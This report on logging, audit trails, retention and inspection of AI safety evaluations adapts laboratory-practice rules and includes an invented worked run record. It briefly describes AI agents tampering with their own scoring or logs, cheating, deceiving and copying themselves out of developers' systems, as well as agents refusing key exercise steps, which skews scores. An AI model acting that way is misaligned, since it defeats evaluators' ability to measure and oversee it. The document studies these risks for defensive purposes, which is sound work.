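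In its 2021 guidance, *GLP Data Integrity*, the OECD asks laboratories to match their controls to the importance of the data and the risk of something going wrong. A debugging run therefore needs less protection than the final test. The OECD describes trustworthy data with the acronym ALCOA, for attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate. A longer version, ALCOA+, adds complete, consistent, enduring and available, but this doesn't change what the OECD expects, because laboratories already had to keep their data that way.

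| Attribute | What it means | What Model A's log would hold |
|---|---|---|
| Attributable | Readers can tell who or what produced each entry | Model version and provider, staff account, code commit (an identifier for one exact state of the code) |
| Legible | People can read and understand the entry | Prompts and outputs as plain text, with a key to the field names |
| Contemporaneous | Someone or something recorded the event as it happened | A timestamp for every model call, tool action and score |
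| Original | The entry is the first record or a verified copy | Full outputs, saved before any software shortens them |
| Accurate | The entry matches what happened | The prompts and settings that the software actually sent |
| Complete | Nothing relevant is missing | Every run, including crashes, with its purpose and the grader's output |
| Consistent | Entries follow in order and agree with one another | Run numbers without gaps, and one time zone |
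| Enduring | The record survives for the whole storage period | Files in a format that does not depend on one company's software |
| Available | People can find the record when they need it | An index by model, exercise and run |

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, point out that an agent's instructions come partly from the test, partly from the software around the model and partly from the model's provider. A team that saves only its own prompt template therefore has an incomplete record and may never learn that two of these instructions conflicted. Saving the final assembled prompt solves most of the problem, although an outside evaluator may be unable to see what the provider added.

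The log should include the purpose of each run because evaluators make many runs that should not count toward the final results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends tags that separate debugging, development and final test runs. Without these tags, a team could include a lucky development run in the final results and readers would be unable to tell.

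### Audit trails and validated software

An evaluation log records what the model did, and its audit trail lists any changes people later made to the log. WHO's *Guideline on data integrity* classes the audit trail as metadata, or data about other data.

The FDA's 1997 rule on electronic records, 21 CFR Part 11, requires secure audit trails that automatically record the time whenever someone creates, changes or deletes a record. A new entry must not hide the old one. Electronic signatures must show the signer's name, the time and what the signature means, such as review or approval. GLP separately requires a reason for each change.

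Part 11 also requires laboratories to validate their computer systems, which means showing that the software is accurate and reliable and that staff can detect invalid or altered records. Companies complained about the cost, and in 2003 the FDA relaxed its enforcement of the validation and audit trail clauses. The record-keeping duties in GLP still applied.

The OECD varies the amount of validation required with the type of software. For a simple spreadsheet, a laboratory may need only to check the functions against its written requirements. For a ready-made program, it can rely partly on the supplier's documented tests, but if it modifies the program, it must fully validate the modified version.

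That is a sensible rule for AI evaluators, who often combine a general framework with graders they wrote themselves. One such framework is Inspect, free software from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Evaluators could rely partly on the framework's existing tests and spend most of their effort on the grader. For Model A, staff could give the grader 50 strings whose correct verdicts they already know. They could also stop a run halfway to see whether the log keeps the interrupted run, and compare the settings the software sent with those in the protocol.

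### One complete record

The record below comes from an invented run in Model A's final test. The review board had approved 60 new exercises with ten attempts at each, or 600 runs.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Run | 364 of 600: exercise 37, attempt 4 |
| Purpose | Final test, protocol version 3 |
| Launched by | Staff account 12 |
| Model and provider | Model A, version 2026-11-02, through the developer's API, with safety filters on |
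| Code | Commit 4e91c07; exercise machine 37, version 1.2 |
| System prompt | "You are testing the security of an isolated practice network." |
| Task prompt | "Find the flag on the target machine and submit it." |
| Settings | Temperature 1.0; high reasoning effort; at most 200 tool actions and two hours |
| Start | 18 November 2026, 09:14:02 UTC |
| Tool action 1 | 09:14:31: listed the target's network services; output: one web server |
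| Tool action 2 | 09:15:10: opened the server's front page; output: a link to a backup folder |
| Tool action 3 | 09:15:48: downloaded the folder; output: one text file |
| Tool action 4 | 09:16:05: read the file; output: a line containing the flag |
| Reasoning | Developer's summary, 212 words, saved as file 364-R; developer withheld the full text |
| Submission | flag{river-41}. |
| End | 09:16:20 UTC; model submitted an answer |
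| Grader's input and rule | Expected flag{river-41}; the two strings must match exactly |
| Grader's output | Fail, from grader version 1.3.0, at 09:16:21 UTC |
| Hash of run 363 | a07e…51 |
| Hash of this record | c93b…e8 |
| Later entry, number 611 | 20 November 2026, 14:40 UTC: staff account 3 added the verdict Pass from grader version 1.3.1, which ignores a final full stop; reason: amendment 2; all 600 runs regraded |

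In a real log, the exact commands and their full output would replace the short descriptions of the tool actions.

The last row shows why the log needs an audit trail. Model A found the flag, but the first grader marked the run as failed because of a full stop. Two days later the lead evaluator corrected the verdict without erasing the original, so the second team can see who made the change and why, and can confirm that the new grader regraded all 600 runs, not just the failures.

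The log also states openly that the developer withheld the full reasoning, so a reader won't mistake the summary for everything the model wrote.

### Making later changes visible

Kadu and colleagues used hashes to freeze their plan before testing. Evaluators can use hashes to protect the log as well, by computing each record's hash from its own text and the hash of the record before it:

hash of run 364 = H(record 364, hash of run 363)

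H is a public function such as SHA-256, which turns a text of any length into a 64-character code called a hash. If someone changes "Fail" to "Pass" in run 200 after the test, that run's hash no longer matches its text. If they replace the hash, run 201's hash no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log.

A person who controls the whole log can defeat a hash chain by recomputing every hash, which takes less than a second for 600 runs. The chain therefore offers little protection until somebody outside the team holds a recent hash. The evaluator could send the latest hash to the review board every hour.

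Append-only storage lets software add entries but stops staff from editing or deleting them. A hash chain only detects such changes, so the team would then have to reconstruct the original from a backup. However, an administrator may be able to switch off append-only storage. Using both methods takes little extra work, and the outside copies of the hashes would reveal any entries changed while the storage protection was off.

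Neither method shows that the software recorded the runs accurately or that the team logged every run. A team could do all 600 runs twice and log only the set it preferred. To make this harder, the software should reserve a run number and send it to an outside party before each run begins. The developer's count of API requests provides another check. If its servers handled 1,200 runs and the log contains 600, the evaluator should explain the difference.

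NIST, the US standards agency, notes that an AI agent under test may interfere with its own scoring. The agent may also interfere with the records, so evaluators must keep their logs where it cannot access them.

### Where reconstruction fails

With good logs, a second team can regrade the 600 saved runs and should get the same score, but running Model A again may give a different one.

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token, a word or piece of a word. At temperature zero, the model should always pick the most likely token, but the network warns that outputs still vary, partly because of how providers process requests in batches. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can slightly change the result. An ordinary program gives 0.6000000000000001 for (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3, but 0.6 for 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). Batch size can change the order of such sums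 inside the model. When two tokens are almost equally likely, the small difference may change which one the model picks, and that can change everything it writes afterwards.

Rounding differences can change a token when a test is rerun, and longer tasks give this more chances to happen. If rounding changed one token in 10,000, a 5,000-token answer would come out identical about 61% of the time, but a 50,000-token run would do so less than 1% of the time. A team repeating the test should therefore compare success rates over many runs and not expect matching transcripts.

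Providers may also store a model's weights at lower precision to save money, reduce how much text it can take in, or introduce a software fault, all without changing the model's name. The network suggests comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating large differences. This catches a model that was degraded from the start, but not one that the provider changed partway through the test.

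The team could run the same control tasks on the first and last days to catch a change during the test. The set would need to be fairly large, because with 50 independent attempts each time, a drop in the true success rate from 60% to 40% would fail to reach statistical significance about half the time. Asking the provider to log and disclose configuration changes would be more reliable, though the evaluator would have to trust the provider's account.

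Once a developer retires Model A, outsiders can't collect new data on it, though the second team could still regrade the old runs and look for mistakes. The storage period for the weights therefore matters as well as the period for the logs.

AI graders create the same problem, because their providers update and retire them too. Kirgis and colleagues recommend saving the grader's input, its rubric (the written marking rules) and its decision. If the original grader is no longer available when Model B is tested, the evaluator can use the new grader to grade Model A's saved answers too. Otherwise, a three-point difference between the models might come entirely from the change of grader.

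### What editors found when they asked for raw data

The best evidence that raw data exposes problems comes from journals. *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle, 2020) assessed 526 trials sent to that journal over about three years. The journal had individual patient data for 153 of them, usually in a spreadsheet with a row for each participant. Carlisle found false data, such as copied rows and impossible values, in 67 of these 153 trials (44%), but in only 6 of the 373 trials without such data (2%).

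That comparison exaggerates the effect, because the journal did not choose at random which authors to ask. Carlisle at first requested spreadsheets only for trials that looked suspicious. In 2019 the journal began to ask for them routinely from the countries that submitted most manuscripts. It is fairer to compare all submissions before and after this change:

| | Before March 2019 | After March 2019 |
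|---|---|---|
| Trials submitted | 314 | 212 |
| Trials with spreadsheets | 16 (5%) | 137 (65%) |
| Trials in which Carlisle found false data | 12 (4%) | 61 (29%) |

If false data was equally common in both periods, Carlisle missed it in about 78 of the earlier trials. Some of the increase may have come from looking harder, but in one trial the spreadsheet clearly helped. Carlisle had edited the paper through five revisions without spotting a serious problem, and the journal published it in March 2019. When the spreadsheet arrived afterwards, Carlisle sorted its 536 rows by age, height and weight and found blocks of copied data.

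Carlisle considers the paper's main weakness to be that it relies on one person's opinion of which trials were beyond saving. Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall (2024), in *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, reanalysed 209 of the later trials but used the original investigations, so their work does not remove that weakness. Patient data were available for all 35 trials with faults bad enough to justify retraction. Researchers had preregistered 33 of the 35, almost the same share as among the other trials, so preregistration did not help editors spot false data.

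In *No raw data, no science*, Miyakawa (2020), an editor of the journal *Molecular Brain*, describes requesting the raw data for 41 manuscripts before sending them to reviewers. The researchers withdrew 21. Miyakawa rejected 19 of the other 20 because the data was inadequate, and in seven of those cases it did not match the reported results. Fourteen of the 40 failed manuscripts later appeared in other journals. For 12 of these, Miyakawa requested the data behind one figure, and nobody supplied a full set.

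Miyakawa suspects that some of the data never existed. But the requests went only to authors whose results looked "too beautiful to be true". These authors also had to correct their statistics, so some may have preferred a journal that asked for less work. We can therefore infer little about ordinary manuscripts from the 98% failure rate.

Routine requests to less suspicious authors went much better. Bramley (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given you*, reports that 87% of authors supplied patient data when *Anaesthesia* asked for it during the review of 68 trials. For six trials (9%), the request alone prompted authors to find mistakes in their own manuscripts. AI developers and institutes could encourage evaluators to check their own work in the same way by telling them at the outset that someone else will receive the logs.

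Others often need the analysis code as well as the data to reproduce a result. *Analytic reproducibility in articles receiving open data badges* examines 25 psychology papers whose authors had shared their data. The researchers could reproduce the chosen results of only nine papers without help, mainly because the papers described their analyses unclearly. With the authors' help, they reproduced the results of another six. The remaining discrepancies did not appear to change any paper's conclusions, which suggests that most were slips rather than attempts to mislead.

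The 44% in Carlisle's study can't be used to estimate how many AI evaluations contain false data, because software writes most evaluation logs and staff have fewer chances to invent a missing measurement. Mistakes in tasks and grading are probably more common, and a reader can find them only by checking the records behind the final score.

### How reading logs has changed AI scores

Kirgis and colleagues studied 13 models on 50 tasks from τ-Bench Airline, a test in which AI agents serve airline customers and have to follow company policy. They measured how often a model would succeed on all five attempts at a task. Using logs of the runs, they found faults in 25 of the tasks. Nine had official answers that conflicted with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or grading. Without these tasks, the average score rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

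The meaning of the higher score depends on whether the excluded tasks were correctly diagnosed as broken. A score of 20.8% on 50 tasks is equivalent to 10.4 tasks solved, and 40.0% on 25 tasks is equivalent to 10, so the models had solved almost none of the excluded tasks. That could be because the tasks were broken or because they were very hard. The search for broken tasks had started from those that nearly every model failed, and dropping such tasks would raise the score even if nothing were wrong with them.

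The diagnosis is still credible. The AI judges looked for faults without seeing whether the model had passed, and people then checked each task by hand. Another team had independently found many of the same faults. An evaluator who makes such a correction in a safety study should still publish both scores and let outsiders inspect the excluded tasks.

The logs also showed that GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to give in when a customer pressed for a refund or upgrade that the policy forbade, even though the two models scored about the same. This comparison used only 13 tasks, so the ratio is imprecise, but a company choosing a customer-service agent would still want to know about the difference.

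Grading faults have lowered other scores. Kirgis and colleagues list a scoring bug in METR's HCAST tasks that led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and overly strict grading in CORE-Bench that led to a 17% underestimate for Claude Opus 4.5. In a test of dangerous capabilities, errors like these could make a model look safe enough to release without extra protection.

Refusals can have the same effect. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) describe unexpectedly low results on Cybench, a set of 40 break-in exercises much like Model A's. When they read some of the logs, they found that the agent had declined key steps as "too dangerous" or had stopped partway. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" caught only some of the refusals, because models refuse in many ways.

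Suppose Model A succeeded in 120 of its 600 runs and refused in 150 others. Its score would be 20%, but its success rate in the runs it did not refuse would be 27%. Refusals may well protect the public, but they are evidence about the model's safeguards rather than its ability. The 27% figure may be too high if the model refused mainly on the harder exercises. The best response is to rerun the exercises it refused, with the filters off or a prompt that avoids refusals, and report both results.

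Evaluators can't read every transcript themselves. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 test transcripts and reports problems such as refusals and faulty use of tools. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, warns that spot checks can easily miss rare behaviour. If 5 of Model A's 600 runs contained cheating, someone who read 30 runs at random would have about a 23% chance of seeing at least one of the five.

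AI tools can search all 600, but then one AI model is judging another's work. Kirgis and colleagues reply that spotting a particular behaviour in a transcript is much easier than carrying out a long task. This is plausible for obvious behaviour but less so for subtle deception. They recommend measuring the tool's error rate by comparing its labels with human ones on logs that nobody used to write its instructions.

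Evaluators should also record the search itself. Dubois and colleagues removed empty and incomplete runs before their analysis, which makes the data tidier but could hide a refusal that ended a run early. Evaluators should filter a copy of the data and keep the original. They should also save the search tool's version, its instructions and every label it assigned. *Transect* (2026), a tool for analysing long agent logs, gives each result an identifier that links it to the attempt it came from. If the second team doubts that Model A refused in run 212, it can open that run and read what the model wrote.

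## How long records are kept and who holds them

The second team can check run 212 only if somebody still has the file. For *The Availability of Research Data Declines Rapidly with Article Age*, Vines and colleagues (2014) asked for the data behind 516 biology papers that were between 2 and 22 years old. They received 101 data sets and were told that the data for another 20 papers still existed but was in use. Among papers whose data status was reported, the odds that the data still existed fell by 17% with each year of the paper's age.

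The odds here are the number of surviving data sets for every lost one. If 90% survived at first, the odds would be 9 to 1. Ten years later they would be 9 × 0.83¹⁰, or about 1.4 to 1, so 58% would survive. After twenty years, about 18% would.

The odds of finding a working email address for an author also fell, by 7% a year, and some of the data was on storage media that nobody could read any more. Online storage has made obsolete disks less of a problem, but staff still leave and accounts still lapse, so evaluators who rely on individuals to keep logs should expect to lose some logs.

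### When the clock starts

FDA's GLP rule gives three periods and lets a laboratory follow whichever is shortest:

- two years after FDA approves the product that the study supports
- five years after the company submits the results to FDA
- two years after the study ends, if nobody submits it

The two-year period after approval is shorter than the five-year period after submission only if approval comes within three years of submission. A laboratory could therefore discard its records in 2025 for a drug that FDA approved in 2023, even though patients may take the drug for decades. Studies that support a request to begin human trials always have the five-year period.

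EPA's *Retention of records* (2011) requires laboratories testing pesticides to keep records for the longest of several periods, one of which lasts as long as the company holds a permit that depends on the study. For industrial chemicals, eCFR's *Retention of records*, part of the US government's online code of regulations, sets a minimum of ten years from the date the rule requiring the test takes effect.

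The OECD principles, which the European Union's *Directive 2004/10/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2004) reproduces, let national authorities decide how long records must be kept. If an authority has not set a period, the OECD recommends keeping records for as long as a regulator might ask for an audit, and for at least three inspection cycles.

GCP also defers to local law. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026) tells sponsors to follow the applicable rules and to notify investigators in writing when they no longer need the records. The EU's clinical trials regulation requires records to be kept for at least 25 years after the trial ends, according to *Updated retention good practice guidance* from Arkivum, an archiving company. Britain has the same minimum under rules that took full effect in April 2026, according to the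 government's *Archiving and retention of clinical trial records*.

### What AI law requires

The EU Code of Practice requires more record-keeping than either American law. Its signatories, who include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, undertake to keep a detailed description of each model's evaluations and results for at least ten years after the model reaches the market. However, a second team could not regrade 600 runs from even a detailed description. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), signatories must also keep their documentation of serious incidents for at least five years.

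California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments but does not require them to keep the test records. Its only retention rule is that a developer that redacts a published document must keep the unredacted version for five years.

New York came close to requiring test records. An earlier print of the RAISE bill in the New York State Senate would have required large developers to keep information on their tests and results for as long as a model was deployed, plus five years, in enough detail for third parties to repeat the tests. The Act as first signed still required developers to record and retain tests and results, according to a law firm's summary on JD Supra. On 27 March 2026, the governor signed an amendment that repealed the original article and replaced it. BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026) lists the amendment as chapter 96.

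The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its transparency and reporting rules contain only one retention duty, which is California's requirement to keep unredacted information for five years. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) note in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the law lets a new state office make rules. The office might try to restore the deleted duty, but developers could reply that the legislature removed it deliberately.

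Suppose Model A's evaluator finishes its test and delivers the results on 1 December 2026. The developer releases the model a month later and retires it on 1 July 2028. The table applies each rule to the evaluator's logs, treating the model's release as an approval and its time on the market as the period a permit is in force.

| Rule | When the evaluator could destroy the logs |
|---|---|
| FDA: the shortest period | January 2029 |
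| EPA pesticide rule: the longest period | December 2031 |
| OECD: three inspection cycles, if inspectors come every two years | December 2032 |
| Earlier RAISE text: deployment plus five years | July 2033 |
| EU clinical trials regulation | December 2051 |
| EU Code of Practice | At any time, but the developer must keep a description of the evaluation until January 2037 |
| SB 53 and the final RAISE Act | At any time |

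The retention period that New York dropped, which ran until five years after a model's retirement, is probably the best one for AI. The EU requires clinical trial records to be kept for 25 years, partly because a drug can cause harm long after a patient takes it, whereas developers often replace an AI model within a year or two. Five years after retirement would leave time to investigate most incidents. Internal use should also count as deployment, because developers use some models without ever releasing them. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't retire it, because other people have copies, so those records need a long fixed period, such as the EU's 25 years.

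An outside evaluator may not know when a model leaves service. Contract laboratories complained to FDA that they had the same problem with approval dates, and FDA told them to write contracts that require sponsors to notify them. Evaluators could put a similar requirement in their contracts with developers.

### The archivist, old file formats and closures

Under GLP, one named person is responsible for the archive. Only authorised staff may enter it, and it must be indexed so they can find material quickly. The OECD principles also require a record of everything that goes in or out. In an AI evaluation, the archivist would control the locked store of logs, and the lead evaluator could read it but not change it.

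Besides the data from each study, the European Union's text of the principles lists staff training records, evidence that the software worked properly, and every past version of the laboratory's written procedures among the material to be archived. Someone asking in 2033 why 600 runs had been regraded would need both versions of the grader and the instructions staff were following at the time.

Intact files can become unreadable when the software that opened them is no longer available. When an archive changes its storage media, formats or software, the OECD expects the laboratory to validate the system again to confirm that the records are unchanged and that people can still find and read them. Before retiring a system, the laboratory can convert the data, move it to another system or print it, but it must keep the audit trails and other metadata with the data.

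Converting a log to a new format changes its hash, so a converted copy of run 364 will not match the hash that the review board received. The archivist should keep the original logs with the converted copies, regrade both sets and confirm that all 600 verdicts agree.

When an American GLP laboratory closes, it must transfer its records to the sponsor's archives and notify the FDA in writing. The OECD principles likewise send the archive to the sponsor if the laboratory has no legal successor. This would be a bad rule for AI, because an evaluator that ran out of money after publishing a damaging report would have to hand the only evidence for its findings to the developer it had criticised.

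GCP has a more suitable principle. The European Medicines Agency's guideline does not let the sponsor have exclusive control of the data in a trial's collection systems, because the sponsor could then change the data without detection. An AI evaluator could protect its logs in a similar way by depositing a copy with a university or government institute at the end of each study.

### Keeping a copy of the tested model

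The FDA requires laboratories to keep reserve samples of the tested substance only for studies that last more than four weeks. The laboratory keeps them for as long as it keeps the records, or until the samples have decayed too much to be worth testing.

The FDA learned from studies of generic drugs that it matters who holds the samples. A company that wants to sell a generic has to show that the body absorbs it like the brand-name drug. In several cases, the FDA found that the company had sent the testing laboratory the brand-name drug disguised as its generic, so the study had compared the brand-name drug with itself.

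FDA's *Retention of Bioavailability and Bioequivalence Testing Samples* (1993) makes whoever runs the study responsible for keeping the samples. The company sends a single supply, and a contract laboratory chooses at random which part to use and which to keep. One commenter argued that the applicant was the logical party to store samples for years, and others said that some hospitals and universities had no room. FDA kept the requirement but allowed laboratories to use an independent storage company. FDA's *Retention Samples* describes missing samples as one of the most common findings in inspections of these laboratories.

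An AI developer could deceive evaluators in the same way by giving them a version with extra safety training and releasing another under the same name. In a milder case in April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model, tuned for conversation, on the LMArena leaderboard and released a different version to the public. Meta had labelled the entry as experimental, but someone who saw only the ranking could easily have missed that.

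For an evaluator who tests through an API, the closest equivalent of a reserve sample is a stored copy of the weights or guaranteed later access to the same model. That guarantee has to cover more than the model's name. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*, sent identical requests to 14 commercial deployments of AI models, and every deployment gave differing answers to at least one request. One Google model gave consistent verdicts within each of two days, but one or two of its 70 verdicts changed between the days under the same model name.

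A useful reserve copy includes the software that runs the model, its settings and a record of the hardware, as well as the weights. Suzuki also ran an open model on a private server and sent it 70 prompts from eight senders at once. With a setting that stops simultaneous requests from affecting one another's arithmetic, all 350 outputs matched those from an earlier run, but with the setting off, the output varied on 58 of the 70 prompts. The results also depended on the type of processor.

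That hardware will eventually be hard to find, so a stored model has a kind of shelf life. Drug companies raised a similar objection to keeping samples past their expiry date. FDA answered that chemists could still tell whose product an expired sample was from its binders and fillers. Similarly, a stored model that no longer reproduces its old transcripts word for word could still help settle which model the evaluator tested, if its success rates on the same tasks were close to the original ones.

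### What storage costs, and who should hold the weights

Suppose an evaluation has 500 tasks with ten runs of each, and each log is 2 MB. The logs total 500 × 10 × 2 MB = 10,000 MB, or 10 GB, which would fit on a phone. The table compares these logs with other things an evaluator might want to keep, assuming storage costs two cents per gigabyte per month.

| Item | Assumption | Size | Cost of one copy for 25 years |
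|---|---|---|---|
| Text logs | 2 MB a run | 10 GB | $60 |
| Logs with screen images | 50 MB a run | 250 GB | $1,500 |
| Practice machines for the tasks | 2 GB each | 1,000 GB | $6,000 |
| Weights of Suzuki's open model | 31 billion parameters, one byte each | 31 GB | $186 |
| Weights of a very large model | 1 trillion parameters, two bytes each | 2,000 GB | $12,000 |

The very large model takes up 200 times as much space as the text logs, but the $12,000 storage cost is trivial compared with the cost of training it. Evaluators therefore have no financial reason to delete logs after two years, nor do developers to delete the weights of retired models. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. That would preserve the evidence after a model is retired, but not if the company failed. The promise also doesn't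 give outside evaluators the right to use the old models.

The main objection to keeping extra copies of a model's weights is that someone could steal them and run the model without any of the developer's safeguards. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights. Kodama and Chen explain that the Code of Practice requires signatories to defend their models against outside thieves and insiders, including a model that tries to copy itself out of the developer's systems. A small evaluator could rarely match those defences.

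For most models, the developer should hold the weights, even though this departs from the FDA's rule. The evaluator would hold the hash of the weights file, and its contract would guarantee supervised access to the weights for as long as it keeps the logs. A dishonest developer could supply the hash of the wrong file. To make that harder, the evaluator should watch the developer load the file with that hash during the test period and rerun a sample of the logged prompts on it.

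This still leaves the only copy with the developer, which has the most to gain from losing it. If a test settled a release decision, an independent archive should hold a second, encrypted copy. Opening it would take two keys, one held by the developer and one by a government institute, so stealing one key would not be enough. The developer could block an investigation by withholding its key, so the law or the contract would have to specify when it must hand the key over.

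### When to delete or seal a record

Keeping everything for years can also do harm. Logs may contain personal data, such as the names of volunteers in an uplift study or details that a model found online. European privacy law generally forbids keeping such data for longer than its purpose requires, although it allows more time for scientific research. The European Medicines Agency's guideline permits changes to an audit trail in rare circumstances, such as when someone has included personal information by accident. The person who removes it must record the change and the reason.

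Removing a name from a hashed log normally breaks the chain of hashes. Evaluators can avoid this by hashing each field separately and computing the run's hash from the hashes of its fields. They can then delete a field's text but keep its hash, and every later hash still matches.

However, short text can be recovered from its hash. A computer can hash all ten billion possible ten-digit phone numbers within minutes and find the match. The software should add a long random number to each field before hashing it, and staff should delete that number when they delete the text.

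Hazardous content needs different treatment because it is often the most important evidence. If a model wrote a working attack on real software or usable instructions for growing a pathogen, that output is the reason for its high score, and a reader who doubts the score will want to see it. The evaluator should move it to a sealed archive, an encrypted store that two authorised people must open together and that logs every access. SB 53 and the RAISE Act similarly let developers redact a public document but require them to keep the full text.

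Some outputs may be too dangerous to keep even there. Before deleting one, two specialists with clearance should grade it independently and sign a description of what it contained. The evaluator would keep the hash, but it can only confirm that a surviving copy is genuine. If no copy survives, nobody can regrade the output, and the signed description is the only record of its contents. The OECD principles require a laboratory that discards a sample early to justify and document the decision. AI evaluators should do the same for any record they destroy.

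Test items are the easiest case. Logs contain the tasks and often the solutions, but these only have to stay secret while the test is in use. The evaluator can publish a hash of the full set of tasks when testing starts, then release the tasks and logs when it retires the test, except for anything sealed for other reasons. Outsiders can then confirm that the tasks are the original ones and regrade the answers themselves.

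## Quality assurance checks and outside inspection

Keeping intact logs is useful only if someone compares them with the published report. Under good laboratory practice (GLP), the study director is responsible for the report, a quality assurance unit inside the laboratory checks it, and government inspectors can visit the laboratory and reject the study.

### Who checks a GLP study

The study director starts the study by signing the protocol and ends it by signing the final report. Before signing the report, the director has to make sure that staff followed the protocol and recorded the data accurately.

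The quality assurance unit can be a department or a single person, but not the study director. FDA and the EPA rule in the eCFR both require it to be "entirely separate from and independent of" the people running the study. The unit keeps a list of every study in the laboratory, inspects each one while it is under way, and checks that nobody departed from the protocol without authorisation. At the end, it compares the final report with the raw data.

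The unit then signs a statement for the report, giving the dates of its inspections and the dates on which it reported its findings to management and the study director. The statement doesn't include the findings themselves. FDA's inspectors don't normally see them either, and FDA told companies in its *Good Laboratory Practice Regulations Management Briefings* (1979) that they need not submit them. This is probably because staff would write less candidly if they expected a regulator to read their notes. FDA can instead ask management to certify that the inspections take place and that someone follows them up.

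OECD's *Advisory Document of the Working Party on Good Laboratory Practice* (2022) describes three kinds of inspection by the unit. An evaluator testing Model A could use all of them:

- A study-based inspection follows one study. Someone would watch the launch of Model A's final test and compare the settings with the protocol.
- A facility-based inspection covers what all studies share, such as computer systems and training. Someone would try to edit a finished log from an ordinary staff account.
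- A process-based inspection covers a procedure that staff repeat often, whichever study it belongs to. Someone would check every few months how staff regrade runs after correcting a grader.

Process-based inspections save time, but the OECD warns that they can mean no one inspects the experimental work in some studies. Some national authorities therefore do not accept them as a substitute for inspecting individual studies. An AI evaluator that runs the same tests on every new model could reasonably rely on process-based inspections for routine work, but a test that could settle a release decision should have its own inspection.

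The OECD wants quality assurance staff to report directly to the laboratory's management, with nobody they inspect above or below them in the hierarchy. In a small laboratory, a person who works on studies in one department may check studies in another. This arrangement would suit AI evaluators with only a few dozen staff. However, quality assurance staff are still part of the laboratory and are no more independent of its customers than the laboratory's managers are.

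A quality assurance unit's statement may also cover less than a reader assumes. *Guidance on content of QA Statement* (2022), from the UK's GLP monitoring authority (UK GLPMA), says that a unit that monitored only one phase of a study must say so clearly. This would usually apply to an AI evaluator's unit, because it can inspect the evaluator's software but not the developer's servers.

Government inspectors have more power than a laboratory's own quality assurance staff. They may inspect and copy the records, and if a laboratory refuses to let them in, FDA will not consider its study in support of an application. The company must still submit the results, so it can't hide an unfavourable study by having the laboratory refuse inspection. FDA also has inspectors look for weak management, including by using the laboratory's list of studies to judge whether any study director has taken on too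 many.

Each country inspects its own laboratories, even when other countries use the data. INAB's *Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) Compliance Monitoring Programme* explains that INAB, Ireland's accreditation board, inspects Irish laboratories, audits some of their studies, and reports on its inspections to the European Commission and the OECD every year. Foreign authorities have no legal power to inspect in Ireland, so they ask INAB for help. An international agreement to accept AI evaluations would need similar inspectors, because a government is unlikely to rely on a foreign test unless someone it trusts can check it.

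### How ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation differs

ISO/IEC 17025 is the international standard for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories. An accreditation body examines whether a laboratory can carry out specific listed tests, such as measuring lead in drinking water. The laboratory must show that its methods work, estimate its measurement uncertainty, and compare its results with other laboratories' where it can. GLP requires each study to have a protocol, a director and a signed quality assurance statement, none of which ISO/IEC 17025 requires for each test.

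The two systems also use the term "quality assurance" differently. The OECD notes that in the ISO standards it can include managing and improving the laboratory's procedures. The OECD's *Position Paper on Quality Improvement Tools and GLP* (2022) says that the GLP principles do not explicitly require general procedures for continuous improvement.

AI evaluators could borrow from both GLP inspection and accreditation. The comparisons between laboratories that come with accreditation would be especially useful, because they can expose poor elicitation. Suppose five evaluators test the same model on the same tasks, and four get about 30% while the fifth gets 12%. The fifth may have followed its protocol and kept faultless logs, in which case a GLP inspector would find nothing wrong. But accreditation doesn't show whether a competent laboratory was careful on the day it tested a particular model.

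### Checking AI tests and AI companies

Developers run most AI safety tests themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents developers publish about their models, and finds that 68% were internal. A separate quality assurance unit inside each developer would therefore be able to check more tests than any outside inspector currently can.

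The UK government has required quality checks on outside submissions to its collection of tests for autonomous AI systems. *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard*, by Black, Arbeid and colleagues, calls for a log showing that a person or a leading model has completed at least one sample from each category of task. The test's writers must also run it on a leading model and read the logs for connection errors, broken tools and other failures that could lower the score. Any scoring program they wrote needs its own tests. A reviewer from the government's AI institute then decides whether to accept the submission.

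These checks are sensible, but one completed sample is a weak requirement. Half the tasks in the airline test that Kirgis and colleagues studied were faulty, and a test with that many faulty tasks could still produce a completed sample. The standard also applies only to the test before it is used in a study, so these checks won't reveal whether an evaluator later runs an approved test with the wrong settings.

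In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that auditors examine the whole company. They argue that a model can cause harm without being released, and that the company's security and decision-making matter in addition to the model's test scores. Auditors would check the company's safety claims and compare its practices with its policies, the law and good practice elsewhere in the industry.

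The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can support. Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the best of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI. At this level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly draw conclusions about the properties of a particular system. AAL-2 is the proposal's near-term goal for the most advanced companies. It gives auditors more confidential information, and they rely less on the company's statements and examine its risks more broadly. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

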